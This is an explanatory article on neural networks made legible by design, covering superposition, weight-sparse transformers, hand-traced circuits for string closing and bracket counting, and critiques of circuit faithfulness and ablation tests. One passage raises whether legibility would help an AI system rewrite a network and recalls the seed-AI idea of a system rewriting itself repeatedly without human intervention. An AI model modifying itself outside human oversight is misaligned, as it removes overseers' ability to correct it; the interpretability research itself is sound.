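# Neural networks built to be legible, and what legibility costs in performance

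## What makes a neural network legible by design?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its average error on that task is called its loss. A large model has billions of weights, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web of connections too dense for people to decipher easily.

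Most researchers who want to know what a neural network computes train it first and investigate afterwards, which is called post-hoc interpretation. Others constrain the training, for example by forcing most weights to zero, in the hope that the network's internal parts will be understandable. A network trained this way is legible by design. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a causal test to decide which networks qualify: the readable parts must lie on the path that the computation actually takes, so that changing one of them directly changes the output.

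### Inside a transformer

The smallest part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 1.5 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 1 for inputs of 2 and 3, because 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. For inputs of 1 and 3, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. A unit's output, called its activation, changes with the input even though its weights are fixed after training.

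A layer is a row of units whose outputs are the inputs to the next layer. In an ordinary network, or dense model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each unit depends on nearly every unit in the previous layer.

Today's language models are mostly transformers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and at each token's position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention module and once from a block called an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron:

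new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this additive structure makes the model easier to analyze. The stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so a researcher can examine the contributions one at a time.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads, and each head computes a short query, key and value vector at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. For example, a head can carry the type of quotation mark that opened a string in code to the position where the string has to close. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies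 the stream by a weight matrix to feed a much wider row of units, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Researchers usually mean the units in this wider row when they refer to a language model's neurons.

### Superposition

A person could read a network, though slowly, if each unit were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one concept. Many units in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, and a case with three concepts and two units is enough to show the mechanism.

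Two units can represent three concepts, such as legal Latin, chess openings and knitting patterns, if the units can take negative as well as positive values. The two values are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each concept has an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbours: Latin (1, 0), chess (−0.5, 0.87) and knitting (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the two results. A text with only legal Latin in it sets the units to (1, 0), so the checks return 1 for Latin and −0.5 for both chess and knitting. The two negative values are interference, but they do no harm here because ReLU sets them to zero.

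A text that contains both Latin and chess puts the pair at (0.5, 0.87), and the checks return 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register at half strength. If all three concepts occur together, the arrows cancel and none of them registers.

Sharing two units among three concepts works better than representing only two of them if the concepts rarely appear together. Suppose Latin, chess and knitting each appear independently in 1% of texts. Two or more then appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000, and the shared units fail on those. Giving Latin and chess a unit each and leaving out knitting fails on every knitting text, or 100 in 10,000. If each concept appeared in half of all texts, both arrangements would fail on half of them. Sharing also leaves neither unit with a meaning of its own. The first, for example, goes up for Latin and down for both chess and knitting.

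Networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five concepts in two units. It stored only the two most important when the concepts were common, but all five when each was absent 90% of the time, with their arrows forming a pentagon. Larger networks can store far more concepts because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that frequent or safety-critical concepts may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

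Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models. They cite work in which polysemantic units appeared even though the network had enough units for every concept. A designer therefore can't assume that adding units will make each one represent a single concept.

The best-known post-hoc method for dealing with superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a dense model's activations from a much longer list of candidate features, only a few of which can be active at once. The features often match single concepts better than the model's own units do, but the reconstruction is approximate, so some of the original computation is lost. Superposition may also tangle the weights that connect the features, as an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains, and separating the features doesn't untangle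 those weights.

### Where the constraint goes

Designers have tried constraining almost every part of a network. Sorting their designs by the part that the rule touches gives six groups.

| Part constrained | Rule imposed in training | What a person can then inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most weights are exactly zero | The few connections that each unit has |
| Activations | Only a few units may be active on any one input | The inputs that switch a unit on |
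| Attention | Each position draws on only a few others | Which tokens influence which |
| Modules | A router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts | The route that a token takes |
| Connection functions | Each connection carries a learned one-variable function in place of a single number, as in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) | A plotted curve for each connection |
| Named concepts | Predictions pass through units tied to concepts that people have named, a concept bottleneck | The concepts behind a prediction |

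Weight sparsity is different from activation sparsity. Under weight sparsity, a unit that could take input from 1,000 others might keep only five of those connections, the same five for every text. Under activation sparsity, it can keep all 1,000 connections, but most of the units at the other end output zero on any given text. A mixture of experts, the usual form of the modular design, leaves most of its weights unused on each token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, still count it as dense because almost none of its weights are zero.

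The designs also differ in whether people choose what the units represent before training. With a concept bottleneck, they usually do, but the vocabulary they choose may lack something the network needs. With sparse weights or activations, people have to work out what each unit stands for after training. Barez and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since these designs make a model easier to analyse but leave much of the analysis to do. Researchers have three main ways to measure how much easier the analysis becomes.

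### Scoring legibility

The most direct score is the size of a circuit, the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in Python code, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they ablated as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, freezing the activation of each ablated part at its average value so that it no longer carried information about the input. They then counted the remaining connections. A unit that takes input from one channel of the residual stream and adds its output to one channel counts as two connections. They also ablated the circuit alone to check that the behaviour broke down.

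A small circuit is easier to study than a large one, but researchers measure circuit size only for behaviours they thought to test, and Gao and colleagues concede that compactness does not capture everything people mean by understanding. Compactness also does not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found small, readable circuits that misrepresented the model they came from.

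Another approach scores single units by how well a written description predicts when they activate. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) had a language model write a description of each unit from the passages that activated it most. The language model then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the unit; ten did and ten did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Over 100 randomly chosen units, the average score was 0.866 for a model with sparse activations and 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss.

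That is a large gap, but description scores in general warrant some caution. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with randomised weights. In many settings the features scored about as well as features from trained models, although the randomised networks had learned nothing. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe even if it does nothing useful.

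The test items can also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In these tests, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. Most of the positive passages had the feature's strongest response on the middle token, so a rule that only checked for a mark on that token scored 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. Korznikov and colleagues ran different tests, so this finding does not invalidate their comparison. Adding an untrained sparse network, the kind of control that Heap and colleagues recommend, would strengthen it.

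*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that tests using only a unit's strongest responses also miss its weaker responses and inputs that fit the unit's description but don't activate it. A description can perfectly predict when a unit is active without showing whether that activity affects the network's output.

The third score addresses that last problem by testing descriptions through ablation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters, such as "at the words *import* and *from*". They then tested the rule in both directions. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 intact and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss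 to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the increase. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss to 2.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second, which are both 0.9 here. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its rule covers no more than half of all positions and still holds on new text.

In two weight-sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may have failed because the rules used only nearby tokens and could not express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". For the weights that passed, the rule specifies when the weight matters but not what it computes.

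None of these scores measures how well people can use the explanation. Barez and colleagues propose tests that would, such as comparing how often people fix a model's errors with and without an explanation. Such tests come closer to measuring what someone reading the network would need to change it.

Each of these designs raises two questions, how much worse it performs than a dense model and whether its legibility would help an AI system rewrite the network. Researchers measure the performance penalty in loss, benchmark scores or the computing power needed to match a dense model, and some think the penalty is avoidable. Rewriting a network here means choosing new values or structure for identified parts instead of training it further.

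The idea of an AI that rewrites itself is older than today's language models. In the 1999 mailing-list post *Re: seed AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed to have invented the term, defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* page gives a fuller definition, in which the system starts with little intelligence and rewrites itself repeatedly, without human intervention, until it reasons at a human level or beyond. However, a neural network's source code mostly describes how to multiply and add, and what the network has learned is in its weights.

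## How are weight-sparse transformers built, and what can be read in them?

Setting most weights to exactly zero directly avoids the tangled weights that sparse autoencoders leave, because a zero weight can't carry interference from one concept to another. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models calls this guarantee the method's big advantage. However, the models are very expensive to train, and the researcher considers even the need to train a new model a drawback.

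### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues started from the design of GPT-2. Most of their models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers (channels) at each position, and a context length of 256 tokens. They trained the models on 35 billion tokens of Python code that they generated with two versions of GPT-4. They made 10 billion of those tokens especially simple and repetitive, hoping that interesting circuits would appear even in small models.

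An algorithm called an optimizer (here AdamW) makes the small adjustments to the weights during training. Gao and colleagues add one operation after each adjustment. They keep the *k* weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero:

new weights = largest *k* of (old weights + AdamW's adjustment)

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and the rule also covers the biases and the vectors that represent the input tokens.

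Training selects which connections exist as well as how strong they are, because a weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix has four weights and keeps only the two largest in magnitude. After one step the weights are 0.50, −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the first two are kept and the others are set to zero. AdamW still computes an adjustment for all four. If the next step brings them to 0.51, −0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, the third weight replaces the second.

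The models start fully dense, and *k* falls steadily over the first half of training, which gives better results than imposing the final sparsity at once. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A neuron that loses too many connections can go dead, so the procedure keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron. Many neurons die anyway, which wastes part of the model.

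Gao and colleagues also limit the activations. At several points in each layer, they keep only the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity makes the circuits smaller for a given loss, but too much makes them larger.

The model has one deliberately dense part, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry stores how much the latest token raises or lowers the chance of one possible next token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, several times the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the smallest budget Gao and colleagues tried. It is still easy to read because each entry concerns only one pair of tokens, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

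### Pruning the model to one behaviour

Even 0.9 million nonzero weights are too many to read one by one, so the researchers looked for the parts of the model that produce particular behaviours. They used 20 tasks, each a choice between two answers. One task is to decide from a file's name whether to open it for reading or writing, and another is to decide whether `in` or a colon comes next in a loop.

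A circuit here is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or one place where a module reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Some earlier studies treated a whole attention head as one node, which left the computation inside the head unexplained.

The pruning method gives every node an on/off switch, controlled by a number between −1 and 1. The node is on if the number is positive and frozen at its average value otherwise. A training procedure then adjusts the switches to minimise

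task loss + *c* × number of nodes switched on

where *c* sets how heavily each extra node counts. A switch that jumps from off to on gives the optimizer no slope to follow, so the method calculates the adjustments as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. The same setting applies to every prompt and every token, which prevents a circuit from using different nodes for different inputs.

Once the switches have settled, the method searches for the number of nodes that exactly meets the task-loss target of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the correct token. It also rescales and shifts the model's final scores. Gao and colleagues aren't sure this correction is justified in general. The results depend heavily on the settings, so they ran 256 pruning jobs for each pair of model and task.

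In the main comparison, a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on ordinary Python code, but the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks. The ratio was similar at the other task losses tested. Drori, who also questions whether pruned circuits are faithful, mostly reproduced the result on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. The advantage therefore isn't limited to code, but a factor of 16 may not carry over to other tasks.

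### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand. The simplest one chooses the closing quote for a string, which has to match the opening one. In the prompts, the string comes right after an opening parenthesis, as in `print("hello")`, and the model treats `("` and `('` as single tokens. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The opening token leaves a signal in the residual stream, in channel 207 for a double quote and in channel 205 for a single quote.
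2. Two neurons in the first MLP block each read one of these channels. Neuron 863 detects double quotes and neuron 2790 detects single quotes.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 goes up for either kind of quote, so it marks where a string opened. Channel 460 goes up for a double quote and down for a single one, so it records the type.
4. In a later layer, an attention head takes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460. It therefore finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last position.
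5. The head writes the result to channel 83. A positive number leads to a closing double quote and a negative number to a closing single quote.

Two of the nine edges go into the neurons, four go out of them, two go into the attention head and one goes out of it. The head's query needs no edge because it is practically the same at every position.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the attention step. Suppose channel 985 is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at the five other tokens so far, giving the quote a matching score of 6 and the others 0. Attention converts scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The quote gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 5), or about 0.99, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.01. If channel 460 is +1 at a double quote and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is 0.99, while for a single quote channel 460 is −1 and the output is −0.99.

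The researchers used ordinary code to check the claim about the constant query. Replacing the query with a fixed number raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. A constant therefore preserves most, but not all, of the query's contribution.

Channel 83 also distinguishes between quote types outside the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked it as an especially clear example, and other nodes in the circuit are less consistent.

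The string circuit is close to a best case. The researchers chose the three behaviours because their circuits looked simple, then spent about a day on each, partly removing leftover nodes by hand. Before any manual cleanup, the average circuit in their sparse models had several hundred to a few thousand edges.

### Counting brackets and tracking variables

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with `]` or, when the list is inside another list, with `]]`. The model uses an average to do this, rather than the running count of open brackets that a programmer would keep.

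Each opening bracket produces a signal in three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 sums these signals into one value channel, which is therefore high at opening brackets and low at other tokens. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight, and its output depends on the share of tokens that are opening brackets. The head writes this output to channel 1249, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.

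A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, an extra option that absorbs attention without adding anything to the output. Nearly all the attention goes to the sink when the depth signal is weak, but once the signal is strong enough, attention moves to the actual tokens and the head writes to channel 1079, which leads the model to output `]]`.

Because the circuit relies on an average, it should fail in predictable ways. If the cutoff were 0.15, a simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens would score 0.10 and correctly get `]`, while a nested list with two in ten would score 0.20 and correctly get `]]`. But if a comment before the simple list contained a stray opening bracket, the score might be two in twelve, or 0.17, and the model would wrongly output `]]`. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens would score 0.05 and wrongly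 get `]`.

Gao and colleagues found both failures. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a simple list, the model closed the list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the unpruned model predicted a single bracket, and its accuracy fell as the signal in channel 1249 weakened. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may also be averaging, although another mechanism could have the same weakness.

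These predictions are better evidence than a low task loss because they concern prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Measuring only the model's accuracy on short lists would have given no reason to expect either error.

This account leaves out attention in layer 3, which also writes to channel 1249 and appears to amplify the signal from layer 2. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed this part and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They first checked that the two signals were redundant. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a rescaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. They warn that rescaling without such a check can hide superposition. The depth signal also has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside one list and inside two, so describing when the channel is active would not be enough to explain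 it.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name. Suppose a program defines `current = set()`. An attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the position of the `set()` token. When the name appears again later, a head in layer 6 attends to that position because it carries the same name, and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues give this explanation only as a rough outline.

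### Reading a circuit without knowing the task

All three explanations started from a chosen task. Ideally, a person could start from any neuron and follow its connections until its purpose became clear. How practical this is depends partly on how many connections there are, so Gao and colleagues counted every edge attached to the parts they had explained.

| Behaviour | Parts explained | Edges attached to those parts |
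|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 on 59 further parts that the explanation leaves out |

The researchers are optimistic that someone could work out the string circuit without the task, since there are only 32 other edges to account for, but they doubt it for the other two circuits. A person tracing the bracket circuit would face 1,500 edges without the task data that makes the problem manageable by showing which ones to ignore. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation in these models remain unexplained.

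Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used rules for when a weight matters that don't depend on a task, and they examined some of the edges that the string circuit leaves out. The circuit's edge from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99 out of 1. The rules for two of the neuron's other inputs point to quotation marks in dictionary entries and in docstrings (descriptions inside Python functions). One of these two weights affects the loss too little for its score to mean much. Still, the neuron appears to combine several narrower quote detectors, and the string task uses only one of them.

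Another neuron in the same model shows this division more clearly. It responds to numbers, and its nine input weights encode separate rules for numbers of one, two and three digits. A researcher who looked only at its activations would call it a digit detector.

The score depends heavily on what the rules can express. For example, one weight in the string circuit makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. Rules that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98 at best, because the same mark can open or close a string. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim let the rules refer to the eight previous tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. Across the sparse models, the weights with the largest effect on the loss were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of them passed.

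### Trading capability for legibility

Gao and colleagues compared the loss and average circuit size of models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Two changes to a model affect these measures differently.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to understand, but it also raises the loss, which means the model is less capable.

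Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both legibility and performance. Suppose 1,000 residual channels feed 4,000 neurons through 40,000 nonzero weights, so each neuron has ten inputs on average. If the width doubles to 2,000 channels and 8,000 neurons, the same 40,000 weights give each neuron five inputs on average, which makes neurons easier to trace. The wider model can also do anything the narrower one could, since it can leave the extra neurons unconnected, and it has many more places to put its connections.

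Longer training doesn't bring the same double benefit. It lowered the loss, but the circuits generally became larger.

A wider model still takes more computing power to train, because the optimizer computes an adjustment for every weight, including those that end up at zero. The model with the bracket and variable circuits, which OpenAI released as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, has about 400 million weights in total. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability.

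They had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as an open problem in November 2026. One project has trained larger models with the same technique, but at much milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used networks of about 416 million weights that predict steps in mathematical proofs, with at most 90% of the weights at zero. At least 1 in 10 weights, or about 42 million, are therefore nonzero, instead of 1 in 1,000, so the project doesn't show that extreme sparsity works at that scale.

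Gao and colleagues eventually aim to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. In a comment on the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, perhaps too large to study without automated help. In the existing sparse models, some concepts in the more complex tasks are still spread over several nodes that also do other work. Much wider models might separate those concepts, but Gao and colleagues think a little superposition may be useful to a network however many units it has.

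## Do the small circuits show what the sparse model really computes?

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task even if the full model solves the task in some other way. Anyone who used such a circuit to repair the model would be relying on a wrong account of how the model works. To look for this problem, Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' work on a smaller scale in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, posted on LessWrong in February 2026.

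Drori trained three weight-sparse models and one dense model, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. The next step was to prune them for three tasks:

- **Matching a pronoun to a name.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he".
- **Referring back to the first of two people.** After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it should predict "him".
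- **Ending a sentence.** After "why do you want that key", it should choose a question mark over a full stop.

The sparse models' circuits were mostly smaller than the dense model's, and they also looked readable. In one circuit for the second task, an attention head attends mainly to the early part of the sentence, where the first name is. It copies forward a signal that is positive for female names and negative for male ones, and a positive signal makes "him" less likely. This is a sensible way to do the task, but Drori found four reasons to doubt that such circuits describe the full model.

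### Where the circuits and the model disagree

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task takes about 10 nodes, so the genuine behaviour was at least easier to find. But a low loss and a few dozen nodes don't prove that the model normally does what the circuit does.

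Pruning can produce such circuits because it searches an enormous number of combinations. Even with only 1,000 nodes, there would be more than 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30. Drori cites earlier work in which masking parts of a randomly weighted network was enough for it to do well on vision tasks. A commenter fairly objected that finding a usable screw among random scraps of metal doesn't make real screws uninformative. But researchers can't tell from a low task loss whether they have found a circuit the model really uses or a chance combination that happens to work.

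The second problem concerns attention in one of the pronoun circuits. This circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence picks up the name. Drori says the full model could not have relied on this shortcut. The circuit therefore leaves out how the model finds the name, an important part of the task.

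Some nodes also behave differently in the circuit than in the full model. In a circuit for the second task, node 244 of the layer 1 attention output tracks the gender of the first name and lowers the score of "him" when the name is female. In the full model, the node's value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. Another node separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

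The last problem appears on prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. For the second task, Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right pronoun on such sentences. One is to match the first name's gender, and the other is to choose the opposite of the second name's gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", both names are male in Drori's data, so the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her".

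One of the full sparse models was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The resulting circuits followed different rules, and many were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this situation circuit non-uniqueness. It counts a circuit as faithful if pruning lowers the model's accuracy on the task by no more than a small, fixed amount. It then measures the overlap between two faithful circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 10 edges each and 2 in common would score 2/18, or about 0.11. If both pass the accuracy test, the test gives no reason to prefer either one.

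These results don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori switched off nodes by setting them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, though a commenter had generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Gao and colleagues instead fixed nodes at their average values. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also checked some of their explanations against the unpruned model, which failed on long nested lists as they had predicted from the bracket circuit. The circuits that follow the wrong pronoun rule would have failed a check like that.

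### How removing parts can improve the score

One loophole comes from layer norm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each module and before the model computes its final scores. The version in these models divides every number in the vector by the vector's root mean square.

Suppose the final vector has two channels and the first favours the correct word. In the full model, the nodes' contributions add up to 3 in the first channel and 4 in the second. The root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54, and dividing by it turns the first channel into 0.85. Now suppose a circuit keeps a tenth of the contributions to the first channel and none of those to the second, which leaves 0.3 and 0. The root mean square drops to 0.21 and the first channel becomes 1.41, so the circuit favours the correct word more strongly than the full model does, even with a tenth of the contributions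 to that channel.

The researcher can close the loophole by freezing the divisor, which means using the full model's divisor on the same text, 3.54, in the pruned model too. The first channel then comes to only 0.08, so the circuit needs more nodes to reach the target loss. When Drori froze the divisors, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they became more accurate in one sparse model but less accurate in another, so layer norm can't be the whole problem. Drori adds that luck in choosing the pruning settings may have affected this comparison.

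*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) addresses the same loophole in transformers that classify images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained models, then retrained most of those models to recover accuracy. When comparing circuits, Zhang kept layer norm from dividing by less than it does in the full model. Without this limit, the sparser models' circuits looked smaller than they should have. With the limit, and with circuits matched on how well they reproduced their own model's decisions, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the main sparse models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

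Zhang's result shows that the way researchers extract circuits can change which model looks simpler. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, who imposed sparsity during training and counted edges instead of nodes. Drori wants someone to repeat the main comparison between sparse and dense models with a more faithful pruning method. Until then, the factor of 16 is provisional.

Pruning can also discard nodes that matter when their effects cancel out. Suppose one node raises the correct word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing either one alone would change the answer, but removing both makes no difference, so pruning can leave both out of the circuit. A commenter who works on related methods argued that, in a large network, pruning can produce almost any result with very few nodes by choosing which important nodes to remove together.

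### Stricter ways to switch parts off

As a reverse check, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, and this broke the behaviour. The result rules out the possibility that the circuit is unrelated to the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the nodes play the same role in the full model as in the circuit, or that the other nodes contribute nothing to the behaviour.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that setting nodes to their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They point to a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If two values of a node are equivalent under an explanation, swapping them shouldn't affect the result. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, setting it to any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, shouldn't affect the result either. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than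 the test with averages, and the published circuits don't fully meet the standard.

They defend using averages by arguing that unusual combinations of activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for combinations that help, so it can select even rare ones.

The choice of ablation affects circuits in ordinary dense models too. According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, two well-known circuits turned out to be much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. Each method has its own weakness:

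| What happens to the parts outside the circuit | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | Zero may be far from the part's usual value |
| Fixed at their average | The averages may form a combination that never occurs on real text |
| Given their values from a paired prompt | The test misses anything that both prompts share |
| Given values drawn from ordinary text | Circuits find this much harder to pass than averages |
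| Removed in random subsets | The test can miss a rare but damaging combination |
| Removed in the most damaging subset | Random noise can make a sound circuit fail |

The third method would have overlooked the part of the variable-tracking circuit that copies the variable's name. In one version of that task, both prompts in each pair use the same name, so replacing one prompt's values with the other's leaves the name unchanged, and the circuit would appear complete without that part. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores with this method, but the circuits were less satisfying.

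The commenter who raised cancellation proposed the last two methods to fix it. After pruning chooses which nodes to keep, a second search looks for the subset of the other nodes whose removal raises the loss most. A faithful circuit should still work without them, because the nodes outside it are supposed to be irrelevant in any combination. The search has to remove the same subset for a whole batch of text, since otherwise it could exploit noise in each input separately.

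In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried this on a dense language model with 67 million weights, after splitting its weight matrices into small pieces that add up to the originals. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning left six pieces, which on their own gave a probability of 0.895. Adding back random amounts of the other pieces raised it to 0.969, but adding back the most damaging combination that a search found lowered it to less than 0.0005.

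This circuit would have passed the random test, so the deliberate search for a damaging combination was essential. The jump from 0.586 to 0.895 was also a warning sign, because a circuit that faithfully reproduced the model should be about as uncertain as the model. Zhang scores circuits against the model's decisions, including its mistakes, to avoid rewarding such improvements.

When Bushnaq and colleagues included the damaging combinations in the pruning itself, the circuit grew from six pieces to 150. The larger circuit still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the worst case the search found. But the original six pieces match its two strongest pathways almost exactly. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other recognises that a pronoun is likely after "lost". The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost". The small circuit mainly lacks the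 parts that suppress competing predictions.

So a small circuit can correctly identify some of the parts that matter and still leave out most of the computation. Some of Drori's circuits are worse than incomplete, because their nodes function differently in the full model. We don't yet know how much weight-sparse circuits would grow under the stricter test, and there is no agreed standard for passing it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a circuit should only have to be robust to the changes people realistically expect to make to the model.

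### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the problems of removing many parts at once by removing a single weight and leaving the rest of the model running. This gives a search no opportunity to choose parts that cancel out. They also use text similar to everything the model was trained on, not prompts for one task. In symbols, the score described earlier for a rule that a language model has written is:

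recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Here L is the loss with the weight present everywhere (intact), nowhere (zero), only where the rule applies (rule) or only where it doesn't (elsewhere). A rule that applied to a random 30% of positions would have a recovery of about 0.3 and an inverse of about 0.7, for a score of about 0.3. Because rules can cover at most half of all positions, a random rule would score about 0.5 at best, below the pass mark of 0.75.

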